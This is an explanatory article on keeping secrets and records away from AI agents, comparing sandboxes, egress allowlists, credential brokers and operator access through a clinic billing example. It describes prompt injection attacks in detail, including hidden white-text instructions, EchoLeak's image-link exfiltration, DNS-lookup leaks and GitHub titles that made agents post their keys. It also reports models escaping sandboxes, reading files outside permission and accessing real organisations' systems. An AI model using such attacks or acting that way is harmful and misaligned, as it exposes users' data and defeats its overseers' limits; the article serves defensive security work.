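# Keeping sensitive data away from AI agents: credential vaults, local execution, restricted data stores and confidential computing

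## What an agent can leak, and to whom

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. In each round, the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. People give agents access to mailboxes, files, databases and payment accounts because agents can do little useful work without it. This access creates a risk of disclosure, since an agent can copy anything it can read to somewhere else. Some of the people and machines that handle the data along the way can copy it too.

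Engineers limit the risk in four ways. A credential broker keeps passwords and keys away from the agent and uses them on the agent's behalf. Local execution puts the agent's tools, and sometimes the model too, on machines that the data's owner controls. A restricted data store gives out limited views or computed answers instead of full records. Confidential computing runs software in an enclave, a region of memory that the hardware is designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading. These are usually compared with the cloud sandbox, an isolated environment on a cloud company's servers where the agent's code and commands run. How much any of them helps depends on where the data is while the agent works and who could take it.

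### One step of the loop

A clinic might use an agent for billing. The agent reads incoming e-mail, queries patient accounts in the clinic's database, and makes charges and refunds through an outside payment service. The service accepts any request that includes the clinic's secret key.

The model only turns text into more text. A program called the harness runs the loop, sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model writes. The text the model receives at a given step is its context, which consists of the clinic's instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier tool calls. The tools here read mail, query a database and run code in the sandbox.

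Suppose a patient writes to say that the clinic charged her twice for one visit.

1. The harness fetches her message. Her words now sit in readable form on the mail server and in the harness's memory.
2. The harness adds the message to the context and sends the whole context to the model service. Encryption protects the text on the way. The service decrypts it on arrival, so the text is readable in the memory of the service's machines, and on their disks if the company keeps logs.
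3. The model writes a tool call, a request for this patient's account. The patient's name is in the request, and the harness receives it as plain text.
4. The harness runs the query, and the database returns dates, treatments and amounts. The harness now holds a readable copy of the record. If the agent's code works on the record, the sandbox holds another.
5. The harness appends the record to the context and calls the model again. In most set-ups the full context travels at every step, so a record that the agent fetched once goes back to the model service each time until the task ends.
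6. The model finds the duplicate charge and writes a short program to refund it. The program needs the payment key, which in a careless set-up lies in a file inside the sandbox. If the program fails and prints the key in an error message, the harness copies that message into the context, and the key takes the same road as the patient's record.

Software can in principle compute on data that stays encrypted, which would remove the readable copy in the second step. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of the cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude, too much for interactive work with large models. The survey also points to agent memory, which the six steps leave out. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, so a readable copy can remain after the task ends.

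### Credentials, records and context

The clinic has three different things to protect. One is a credential, such as the payment key, which proves the right to use a service. The agent needs to use the service but doesn't need to see the key, so the clinic can in principle keep the key away from it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in its engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be taken out of it, no matter who tries. If a key leaks, the clinic can cancel it and issue a new one.

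Patient records are harder to protect than credentials, because the agent needs some information about an account to answer a question about it, and a diagnosis can't be revoked once it becomes public. The clinic can only reduce how much the agent sees.

The context needs separate treatment because it leaves the clinic by design. It holds pieces of patient records, the patients' own letters, the clinic's instructions and, after an accident like the one in the sixth step, the key. A clinic could protect its key perfectly and still keep sending readable patient information to another company's servers.

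### Where losses come from

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agent products into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Forough and colleagues study the machines that agents run on, and their list of adversaries includes the infrastructure operator and other customers on the same hardware. For the clinic, the two lists combine into five sources of leaks: injected text, the model's own mistakes or misconduct, a careless or deceived user, the operator, and another customer on the same machine.

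A model can do damage without being told to. The clinic's agent might attach the wrong patient's statement to a reply by mistake, or search the disk for an administrator's password to help it finish a refund. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways to do so that nobody thought to forbid. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests.

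The company has since measured this tendency in more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. However, the output of Mythos 5.2 also mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than that of earlier models, which makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict. In a related test called Siren, which used routine tasks, the newest models misused outside resources in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports this result and adds that Anthropic tells customers in its documentation not to count the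 model's behaviour as a security control.

Users also give data away, usually by accident. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic e-mailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file that holds the employee's Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model had little sign of an attack to detect, because the instruction came from the user. A billing clerk who pastes in a "helpful prompt" from a supposed software vendor would expose the clinic to the same risk.

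Asking the user to approve each risky action offers limited protection. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93% of permission prompts. Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a later controlled study of 1,053 paid testers in which the experimenters replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

The operator is whoever runs the machines or the model service. For the clinic, that means at least the model company and the cloud host, and in practice also a dishonest employee of either or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. None of them has to trick the agent. Forough and colleagues point out that a cloud provider with control of the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read the context in plain text regardless of the application's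 protections.

Another customer on the same machine starts with no such control and has to find a flaw in the isolation between tenants. Cloud companies have defended that boundary for much longer than agents have existed, but it still takes work. Anthropic says network configuration, internal authentication and similar traditional security tasks dominated its preparations before it let Claude run code on shared servers.

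### Prompt injection

Of the ways data can leak, prompt injection is the most specific to agents. An attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them. For example, a stranger could send the clinic a billing question with an extra paragraph in white text on a white background, which the agent would read but the clerk wouldn't see. That paragraph could tell the agent to look up the last fifty accounts and include them in its reply.

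The attack works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Developers mark which parts come from the user, a tool or the model, and train the model to follow these marks. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarises, found that models give more weight to a passage's style than to its marking, so a model can mistake text that sounds like its own reasoning for its actual reasoning.

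EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed in 2025 that hidden instructions in an e-mail could put confidential data at risk in a commercial product. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's mail and documents and placing relevant passages in the model's context. The attacker sent an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could bring that e-mail into the context alongside confidential material, and Copilot would then act on the instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, the security firm that discovered the flaw, named the technique a "scope violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the firm's complaint that an "underprivileged email" should have no bearing on privileged data.

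The attacker, who needed no account or password, then had to get the data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Simon Willison (2025) describes the standard trick, in which the injected text has the model write a link whose address contains the private data. When someone follows the link, the attacker's server records the address. An image requires no click, because the program that displays the answer fetches images automatically. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, explain that the attack evaded the classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions and then got around the filter that removes suspicious links.

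Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the public learned of it in June. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

The underlying pattern is what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a channel to the outside. The clinic's agent has all three because it reads patient accounts, reads mail from strangers, and sends replies. The clinic cannot simply remove one of them, because the agent's job is to answer strangers' mail about their accounts.

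### How often injections succeed

Model makers train their models to ignore injected instructions, which helps considerably. In a November 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting success rates against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure.

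The second figure matters more to the clinic. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1% and *k* at 100, that comes to about 9.5%. Anthropic measured a somewhat lower rate, which suggests that attacks almost always fail on some tasks and succeed fairly easily on others. Repeated attempts still turn a very small risk into a worrying one, and e-mails are easy to resend. An attacker who sends one message to each of a thousand clinics, with a 0.1% chance at each, should expect about one success.

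Newer models do better still on the standard test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, drawn from public competitions like those Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. At least one attack succeeded in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with fifteen. Among other developers' models, the best had a rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. A clinic that picks a small model to save money may get less protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark than larger Claude models.

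These scores depend heavily on who is attacking. In July, Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, could quote a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5. In September the same model scored 4.8%, after Anthropic's reported results had taken in nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. (The rules on which safeguards stayed on had changed too, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.)

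Gray Swan also trained a stronger automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when an extra safeguard inspected tool results before the model acted on them. Even with that safeguard, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the run without the safeguard, every success came through an older model, to which a separate safety filter had passed the request. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 requests it answered itself, which is good news about the newer model, but customers get both models together. Anthropic considers the test far harsher than real conditions because the attacker had been trained on the same scenarios it faced. This seems fair, since a criminal could rent the same model and rehearse but would have to guess the clinic's instructions and tools.

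Some test results are more encouraging. An outside testing firm made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its automatic safeguards on, and none succeeded. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his e-mail assistant, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison, who reports both results, still advises against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible harm. Within weeks of the 720-attempt result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past the same safeguards about 80% of the time. It led the agent to run a program that loaded a malicious file from a downloaded archive. Because the agent never obeyed a hidden instruction, this was not strictly a prompt injection, and a benchmark of injections would have missed it.

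OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* recalls, and Anthropic holds that protection inside the model can never be complete and so cannot stand alone. Even a model that resisted every injection would leave the clinic's data readable to the operator. Protection therefore has to come partly from what the agent and the machines around it can reach, and it can cover one asset against one source of loss while leaving the next exposed. Before the clinic puts any protection in place, all fifteen combinations are open:

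| | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** (the payment key) | | | | | |
| **Records** (the patient accounts) | | | | | |
| **Context** (the text sent to the model) | | | | | |

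## What a cloud sandbox protects

Many agent products run the code their agents write, such as the clinic agent's program to refund a double charge, in a sandbox on a cloud company's servers. The sandbox protects the cloud company, which is running code that a model wrote at a stranger's request, on hardware that other customers share. Anthropic says that no code from its claude.ai chat product runs on the user's computer, so the sandbox there protects the company's infrastructure and keeps customers apart. A sandbox of this kind is less effective at protecting the clinic's data from the clinic's own agent.

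### Walls around the code

Programs on a Linux server work through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and the network. To open a file or contact another machine, a program makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. A container is a group of programs that the kernel limits to part of the machine, with its own files, list of running programs and view of the network. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but all the containers on a server share one kernel. A program that exploits a bug in how the kernel handles a system call may be able to take over the server, including other customers' containers.

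gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts another layer in between. It intercepts the program's system calls and answers them itself, acting as a substitute kernel that runs with few privileges and makes only a small set of requests to the real one. An attacker now has to break gVisor first and the real kernel after that. The extra step takes time, so programs that make many system calls, for instance to open thousands of small files, run more slowly.

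A micro-VM is a very small virtual machine. Each sandbox gets its own complete kernel, and the hypervisor keeps the machines apart with support from the processor. Amazon's Firecracker, for example, simulates little more than a disk and a network card, so it starts in a fraction of a second and has little code for an intruder to search for bugs. Code that takes over the kernel inside a micro-VM controls only that sandbox, and it needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the processor, to reach other customers' sandboxes.

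Most hosted sandboxes also have a temporary file system, which the service deletes when the session ends. Later sessions therefore can't read a patient's file left on the disk or run a malicious program saved there. During the session, the agent can still read everything on the disk.

In April 2026 the security firm Pluto Security (2026) examined the cloud sandbox of Claude Managed Agents, a service then in public beta in which Anthropic runs the harness and the sandbox as well as the model. The testers had an agent explore its surroundings and found that its code ran in a gVisor container as root, the administrator account that may do anything, with the Linux kernel's own filter for system calls off. Pluto Security regards this setup, which would be alarming in an ordinary container, as a deliberate choice, since gVisor is the boundary here and root inside the container has no power outside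 it. When the testers tried to connect to the program that manages the container, it dropped the connection immediately.

Anthropic similarly reports that gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable across its products, and that the component that failed was a proxy it wrote itself to control outgoing traffic.

### The way out

A sandbox with no network connection would keep data in, but the refund program has to reach the payment service. The usual compromise is an egress allowlist. Pluto Security found that the list in Managed Agents worked as follows.

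1. The customer names the permitted addresses. Anthropic writes them into a signed token and stores the token in the sandbox's environment variables, which are settings that any program there can read.
2. A program that wants to contact the payment service sends its request to a proxy outside the container, along with the token.
3. The proxy checks the token and looks for the address on the list. If the address is missing, the proxy returns an error.
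4. If the address is there, the proxy decrypts the request so that it can inspect the contents, encrypts it again and sends it on.

The testers tried to get around the proxy and failed. When they removed the proxy settings, programs could no longer look up domain names. When they connected directly to known IP addresses, a firewall dropped the traffic. The proxy rejected a token from another container. They also tried the internal address where cloud machines can often fetch their own credentials. Their packets left the container but got no reply.

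That is a good result, but the customer has to switch the barrier on. A developer who followed the quick-start instructions got unrestricted internet access, all eight built-in tools (including a command line), and automatic approval of every call to them. Anthropic's documentation recommended a restricted list for real deployments, but the default matters more than anything else Pluto Security found, because a clinic whose developer copied the example would have no egress control.

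Even with the restriction on, the token listed seven permitted addresses, although the testers had allowed only one, GitHub's API. The other six served Anthropic's own purposes, such as error reporting, and one of them led to a test version of Anthropic's API. None of the six appeared in the configuration that the service showed the customer. A companion guide by Pluto Security calls such additions expected, since the platform has to contact its own infrastructure. But a clinic that assured a regulator that its agent could reach only the payment service would have been wrong. Any program in the sandbox could also read the token, so injected instructions could have the agent find out exactly where data might go. Pluto Security reported all this to Anthropic and cautioned that the service was still changing.

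### Permitted addresses and readable files

In its simplest form, an allowlist controls only where a request goes. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to do everything the address can do. It reached this view after an attack in which files left its desktop product through Anthropic's own address, which the allowlist had to permit. The clinic's payment service could have the same weakness. An attacker might open an account there and plant its key in an e-mail, with instructions to create a charge on that account and put patients' names in the description. The proxy would let the request through because the address is permitted, unless it also checked whose key the request carried.

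Some lists of approved sites include unsafe ones by default. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, whose browser could visit only approved sites. The default list included webhook.site, a service that lets anyone create an address and read whatever is sent there. In the same attack, Antigravity's file-reading tools could not open a file of Amazon cloud keys because the project had marked it as off limits. Google's Gemini model, which ran the agent, got around this restriction by printing the file from the command line, where the rule did not apply.

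Data can also leave before an agent connects to any website. Throughout August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in AI agents as the "Month of AI Bugs". One concerned Claude Code, which at the time ran a few network utilities without asking the user. Injected text could make it read a secret and then look up a domain name that began with that secret. The lookup would send the secret to a server controlled by the domain's owner. Anthropic had fixed the flaw before Rehberger published it by requiring approval for those utilities. In the sandbox that Pluto Security tested, the lookup would have failed even without that fix.

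The agent can read whatever the customer puts in the sandbox, including a payment key in an ordinary settings file. Pluto Security confirmed that it can read environment variables, attached files and the standing instructions. It cannot read a credential that the customer stores in the service's separate vault, because that credential never enters the sandbox.

Some of the agent's work happens outside the sandbox, because Managed Agents lets a customer define tools that run in the customer's own application. The model writes a request, the application carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The clinic's database query would probably work like this. Neither gVisor nor the allowlist would restrict that query, so if the application accepted a request for fifty accounts, the agent would receive all of them.

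### What the operator sees

These barriers all restrict the agent's code but not the operator, who runs them. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's proxy decrypts outgoing requests, so the company could read their contents, including any key that a program sends.

Anthropic also keeps the session log, a record of every user message, tool call and result, outside the container, so code that takes over the sandbox can't alter it. But the patient's record therefore remains in the log after the container's temporary file system is gone. The customer can archive a session, which keeps the log and removes secrets from it, or delete it completely. Pluto Security recommends archiving so that the log is available for later investigations. A clinic that wants as few copies as possible might well prefer deletion. As of April, the documentation didn't state where Anthropic stored session data or for how long,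 and a single access key gave access to every agent, session and log in a customer's workspace.

Contracts fill part of the gap. Under "zero data retention", a provider promises not to keep prompts or answers after processing them. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* reports that the two largest American developers now differ on this. Anthropic announced that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It expected customers to dislike the decision. OpenAI kept zero retention and instead uses automated monitors that issue a limited warning signal. Under either policy, the text is readable while the model works on it.

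In autumn 2026 customers began to argue in public about what these companies could see. Kerner (2026) writes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its retention policy. He adds that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the mathematician's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. When biologists made a similar complaint about Anthropic, the company replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The New York Times. The denials may well be true, but the customers had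 no way to check them.

### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, found a way to check at least some providers from outside. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing a fake secret such as a web link, a password or a key to an Amazon cloud account. No legitimate system had any reason to use these secrets. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains that each secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt.

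*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches at companies that host models. None of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated back to mid-July (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). In the largest case, the attackers took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them (Cybernews, *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*). They almost certainly also copied the real customers' prompts that passed through the same machines.

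Other leaks involved no break-in. Many developers reach models through a marketplace, which forwards each prompt to one of many hosting companies or resellers. Several resellers could use ordinary logging features to read and keep prompts. Some prompts that the team sent to American providers reached Chinese AI organisations. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the team sent it and that several other devices opened later. Zero-retention settings did not prevent such visits; Moore explains that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

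The method misses anyone who reads a prompt and leaves the bait alone, so its count is only a minimum. Visiting a link is weaker evidence than using a key, since some software opens links automatically. The stolen keys are hard to explain innocently. The campaign can't support a claim about all providers, and Moore himself recommends going directly to a leading provider or running the model oneself, which costs more. A clinic that buys directly from a large model company avoids the resellers but still depends on that company's defences.

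OpenRouter, a marketplace that carried test prompts, responded on 22 November, saying that nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model endpoints until they pass new checks, in some cases only as a precaution. It has also adopted Moore's method for its own tests. It is unclear which three providers it removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, while *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified them.

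The providers gave different explanations, which ENTER.CO collects. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub and that an outsider had used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself, a Chinese company, from late May to 11 November. Phala reported an intrusion into one of its servers. Atlas Cloud voluntarily withdrew its models while it runs security tests. The companies advised potentially affected customers to replace any secrets that had been in their prompts.

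### The clinic's agent in the sandbox

Suppose the clinic does everything Pluto Security recommends except use the vault. It restricts the network to the payment service and turns off the tools it doesn't need. The payment key stays in a settings file in the sandbox, and the database and mail tools run in the clinic's own application.

Suppose the e-mail with white text arrives, requesting the last fifty accounts. If the agent writes a program to send them to the attacker's server, the proxy blocks the transfer. If the agent instead queries the database and pastes the result into its reply, the data goes from the clinic's application to the model and out through the clinic's mail server without entering the sandbox. Data leaked through a mistaken attachment or a clerk's "helpful prompt" takes the same route. The key can also leak this way if an error message has put it in the context.

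The sandbox therefore gives the copies inside it partial protection against the first three sources of loss. This protection is strongest against other customers on the same machine. It does not cover the context, even against those customers, because the context sits in the harness and on the model service's machines, whose isolation the clinic's sandbox does not improve.

| | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
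|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** (key in a settings file) | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses | No | Yes |
| **Records** (copies in the sandbox) | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | No | Yes |
| **Context** (text sent to the model) | No | No | No | No | No: depends on the model service |

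## Credential vaults and brokers

Anyone who can steer an agent can get a payment key stored in its sandbox. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated this on three coding agents that work on GitHub, the site where many developers store and discuss code. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's report. GitHub can start a program, such as a coding agent, whenever someone proposes a change to a project (a pull request) or reports a problem with it (an issue). The three agents read these texts, which often come from strangers, in the same environment that held the project's keys.

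Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws, pasted the pull request's title into its prompt. Guan wrote instructions into a title, and the agent listed the keys in its environment and posted them on the pull request as a "security finding". Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to plant instructions in an issue's title and comments, and Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own key. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits all three.

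Attacking GitHub's Copilot agent took more work. Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's pages don't display, and someone at the project had to assign the issue to the agent. GitHub had added three defences against key theft. A filter removed keys from the environment of the agent's commands, but left them in two other processes that those commands could inspect. A scanner searched outgoing code for anything shaped like a key, but missed these because the agent had encoded them. A firewall limited the sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub, and the agent sent the keys there in an ordinary code submission.

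Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and blocked the command used in the attack. Guan points out that another command does the same thing. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500. Many projects are safer than these results suggest, because GitHub withholds secrets by default from pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project. Some maintainers override that default so their agent can run.

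Anthropic had found the same weakness in an early design of Managed Agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the design kept credentials in the container where the model's code ran, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who stole them could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing weaker credentials, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them, so it moved the credentials to where code in the container could not reach them.

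### One request through a broker

A credential broker is a proxy that adds the real credential to a request after the request has left the sandbox. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, released an open-source broker in April 2026. Infisical's *Agent Vault* describes the broker in enough detail to follow the clinic's refund through it.

The clinic first stores its payment key in the vault, an encrypted store that the agent can't open. It then adds a rule that specifies the payment service's host and the form in which the key must be sent. The sandbox gets a session token, the broker's address, and a certificate that makes programs there trust the broker. A standard setting directs programs' traffic through the broker, but the agent could delete that setting, so the clinic also has to block every other route out of the sandbox.

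1. The refund program looks up the payment key in its environment and finds a placeholder, a worthless string. It writes its request with the placeholder where the key should be.
2. The program asks the broker for a connection to the payment service and presents the session token. The broker identifies the session and fixes the destination, so the program can't redirect the request later.
3. The broker answers in the payment service's place, with a certificate it has made for the purpose. The encrypted connection from the sandbox ends here, and the broker can read the request.
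4. The broker compares the host with its rules. In the current version, Infisical also lets customers restrict a rule to certain methods and paths, so the clinic can permit refunds and refuse payouts.
5. The broker removes the credential that the program sent and inserts the real key.
6. It opens a second encrypted connection, checks that the real payment service is at the other end, and forwards the request.
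7. The reply travels back through the broker to the program, which sees an ordinary answer.

The request leaves the sandbox like this:

```
POST /v1/refunds
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer PAYMENT_KEY_PLACEHOLDER

charge=1042&amount=85.00
```

It leaves the broker like this:

```
POST /v1/refunds
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer live-7f3c-the-real-key

charge=1042&amount=85.00
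```

If the program crashes and prints its settings, the context now receives the placeholder instead of the real token. A tutorial by ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning jobs, shows customers how to check the separation by inspecting both containers during a run. Searching the worker's environment for the token prints nothing, while the proxy's environment contains the real value.

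The fifth step also stops the attack in which an e-mail supplies the attacker's payment key, because the broker would discard that key and insert the clinic's. A broker that only replaces placeholders would find none and could pass the attacker's key along.

### Who can still read the key

Anthropic added placeholders to Managed Agents in June 2026, according to its *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The customer registers a key under the name of an environment variable and lists the domains that may receive it. OpenAI offers almost the same feature for its hosted sandboxes, with separate lists of the hosts the sandbox may contact and the hosts the proxy may send the secret to. Google's managed agents work this way too, according to *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026). At Vercel, a cloud hosting company, the firewall adds the key to any request to a matching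 domain, without a placeholder.

With all of these, the vault, the proxy and the receiving service hold the key, but the sandbox never does. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company that runs the model also runs the vault and the proxy, so a clinic that moves its key there hides it from the agent but not from that company. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lists every part of Managed Agents as ineligible for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so an American clinic would need another arrangement for patient data, however well the vault protected its key.

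Placeholders also fail with software that has to compute something from the key. Amazon's cloud services, for example, expect a signature that the program calculates from its secret, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. Some programs check the format of a key when they start and reject the placeholder. For signing, OpenAI advises keeping the credential in the customer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the whole operation, so that the sandbox can't read the secret. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's machine that swaps the placeholder for the real credential. It also describes a passthrough option that sends the real token into the sandbox, which removes the main benefit of using a broker.

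Anthropic uses a separate proxy for tool servers, which are programs that offer a service's functions to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The harness sends the proxy the tool call and a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the tool server. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the credential, so a fault in the harness can't copy it into the context. The tool server does receive the credential, and a malicious or hacked server could keep it.

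For code repositories, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox at set-up, then sets up the local git remote to use the token. The remote is the setting that tells the version-control program git where to send changes. The agent can then push and pull code without handling the token, but it is less clear whether a program in the sandbox could find it. Git usually keeps a remote's address in a plain text file, so any program there could read a token embedded in the address. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an outside review from April 2026, describes the token as embedded in the remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox has no way to reach credentials. Both statements can be true only if the embedded value is a stand-in and something outside the sandbox supplies the real token. Anthropic says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox,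 which a customer could test by opening the file that holds the remote's address.

The password manager 1Password passes secrets to a running program on the developer's own computer. Its integration with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appeared in May 2026. Kromhout van der Meer and Menke (2026), in *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI’s Codex*, explain that Codex can set up a project's credentials and list their names, but that the tool server never returns their values. When the finished application runs, it reads the values from a pipe that looks like a settings file. 1Password sends the contents through the pipe on request, without writing them to disk.

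1Password's *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets* says that the secrets exist only in the memory of the process that the user authorised. 1Password's technical documentation contradicts this. The software doesn't distinguish between processes, so once the user has unlocked the file, every process can read it until 1Password locks again or the user disables the file. If Codex runs commands under the developer's account and outside a sandbox, those commands can presumably read the secrets too.

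The approval prompt doesn't solve this. In *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a developer who uses the same mounted file with Claude Code explains that Claude might start the application, a prompt would appear, and the developer might approve what was really a read by the agent. The developer still considers the mounted file the best available compromise between security and convenience. It keeps keys off the disk, but it's a much weaker barrier than a broker on another machine.

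### Using a key without seeing it

Infisical's broker, Agent Vault, keeps credentials from the agent but does not prevent every leak. The company's advertising goes too far in saying that "the agent never sees a raw secret, so it cannot leak anything". When Agent Vault launched, a reader on the discussion site Hacker News objected that anyone who obtained the agent's token for the proxy could still send requests through it. Infisical's Tony Dang agreed that an attacker could get data back that way, and explained that Agent Vault addresses the related but different problem of credential theft.

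Suppose a patient who paid the clinic $2,000 for a procedure sends an e-mail with hidden instructions to refund the payment. The agent writes a correct refund request containing the placeholder. The broker recognises the session, finds the host and path on its list, and adds the key. The patient gets the $2,000 back without needing the key.

Hiding the key still helps the clinic. Someone who steals the real key can use it from anywhere until the clinic cancels it, whereas the patient can act only through the broker, which logs every request. The agent could leak the session token in the sandbox, which is itself a credential, but the clinic can make the token expire with the session and keep the broker off the public internet.

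The usual remedy for misuse is a credential that grants less access. *Sandboxing coding agents* recommends a GitHub token that covers only selected repositories, with the access level set separately for each permission. For example, the agent can change code and comment on issues but can only view the records of automated jobs. A payment key that could issue refunds but not payouts would follow the same principle.

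Narrow tokens can allow more than their owners expect. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes an agent whose token was limited to two repositories but could still be used to open an issue in a third, because GitHub lets any authenticated user open issues in any public repository. An injected instruction could therefore have made the agent publish private data there. The proxy in front of GitHub did not prevent this. GitHub's GraphQL interface receives all operations at the same address, so a rule that checked only addresses could not block harmful operations without also blocking harmless ones.

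Brokers can instead apply rules to each action. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the default policy lets an agent read from GitHub, but the proxy blocks attempts to upload code before they reach GitHub's servers. But the user also pastes a GitHub token into the conversation, which puts the token in the agent's context. Rules about actions limit what the agent can do with a key but don't keep the key secret, so the clinic needs both protections.

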